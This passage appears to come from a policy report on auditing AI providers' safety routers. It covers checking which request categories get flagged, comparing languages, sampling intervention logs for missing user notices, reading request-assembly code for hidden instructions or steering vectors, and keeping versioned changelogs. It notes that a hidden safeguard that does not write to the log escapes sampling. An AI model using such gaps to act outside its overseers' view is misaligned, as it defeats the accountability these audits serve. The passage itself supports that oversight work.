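To check which topics the router covers, the auditor can start with the provider's published description. Anthropic's July 2026 post sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. For Fable 5, Anthropic intends to block the two most dangerous categories, blocks a large fraction of the low-risk one as a safety margin, and doesn't intend to block the benign one. Log analysis is listed as benign, so flagging the network administrator's question about the attached log would be a mistake by Anthropic's own standard. Flagging the later request for an exploit would be intended, because exploit development is in a category the company means to block. An auditor could write several hundred requests for each category and publish how many the router flagged. The same check in September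 2025 would probably have shown that ChatGPT's router covered much more than acute distress.

To compare languages, an auditor should have fluent speakers translate the same harmless questions and check that the meaning hasn't changed. With 20 languages and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each comparison, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the comparisons are independent, so the auditor should repeat any worrying result with new questions before publishing it. For other groups, such as virologists or small AI companies, the questions should come from people who do that work, because an auditor's own virology questions may be too simple to trigger the router.

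Auditors need inside access to find undisclosed interventions. They can take a random sample of interventions from the router's log and check that each user received a notice. If all 300 interventions in a sample had one, the true share without a notice is probably below 1%. But this test would miss a safeguard that doesn't write to the log, and sampling random traffic is unlikely to catch one that acts as rarely as Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Reading the code that assembles each request and answer is more reliable, because any added instruction or steering vector has to enter somewhere in that code.

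The auditor should also look there for rules that serve the provider's commercial interests. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, American Airlines once supplied a booking system to other airlines, and an audit found that the system listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. A safety router could similarly contain a rule that saves the provider money or disadvantages a competitor.

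For the last check, every entry in the change log should give the version, the date, the reason, and the error rates before and after. The EU code already requires companies to include a changelog with a version number and date when they update their report on a model. The provider should also keep each old version of the router runnable for a few years, so that an auditor could rerun a disputed request on the version that handled it. The auditor couldn't do that with only a written description.
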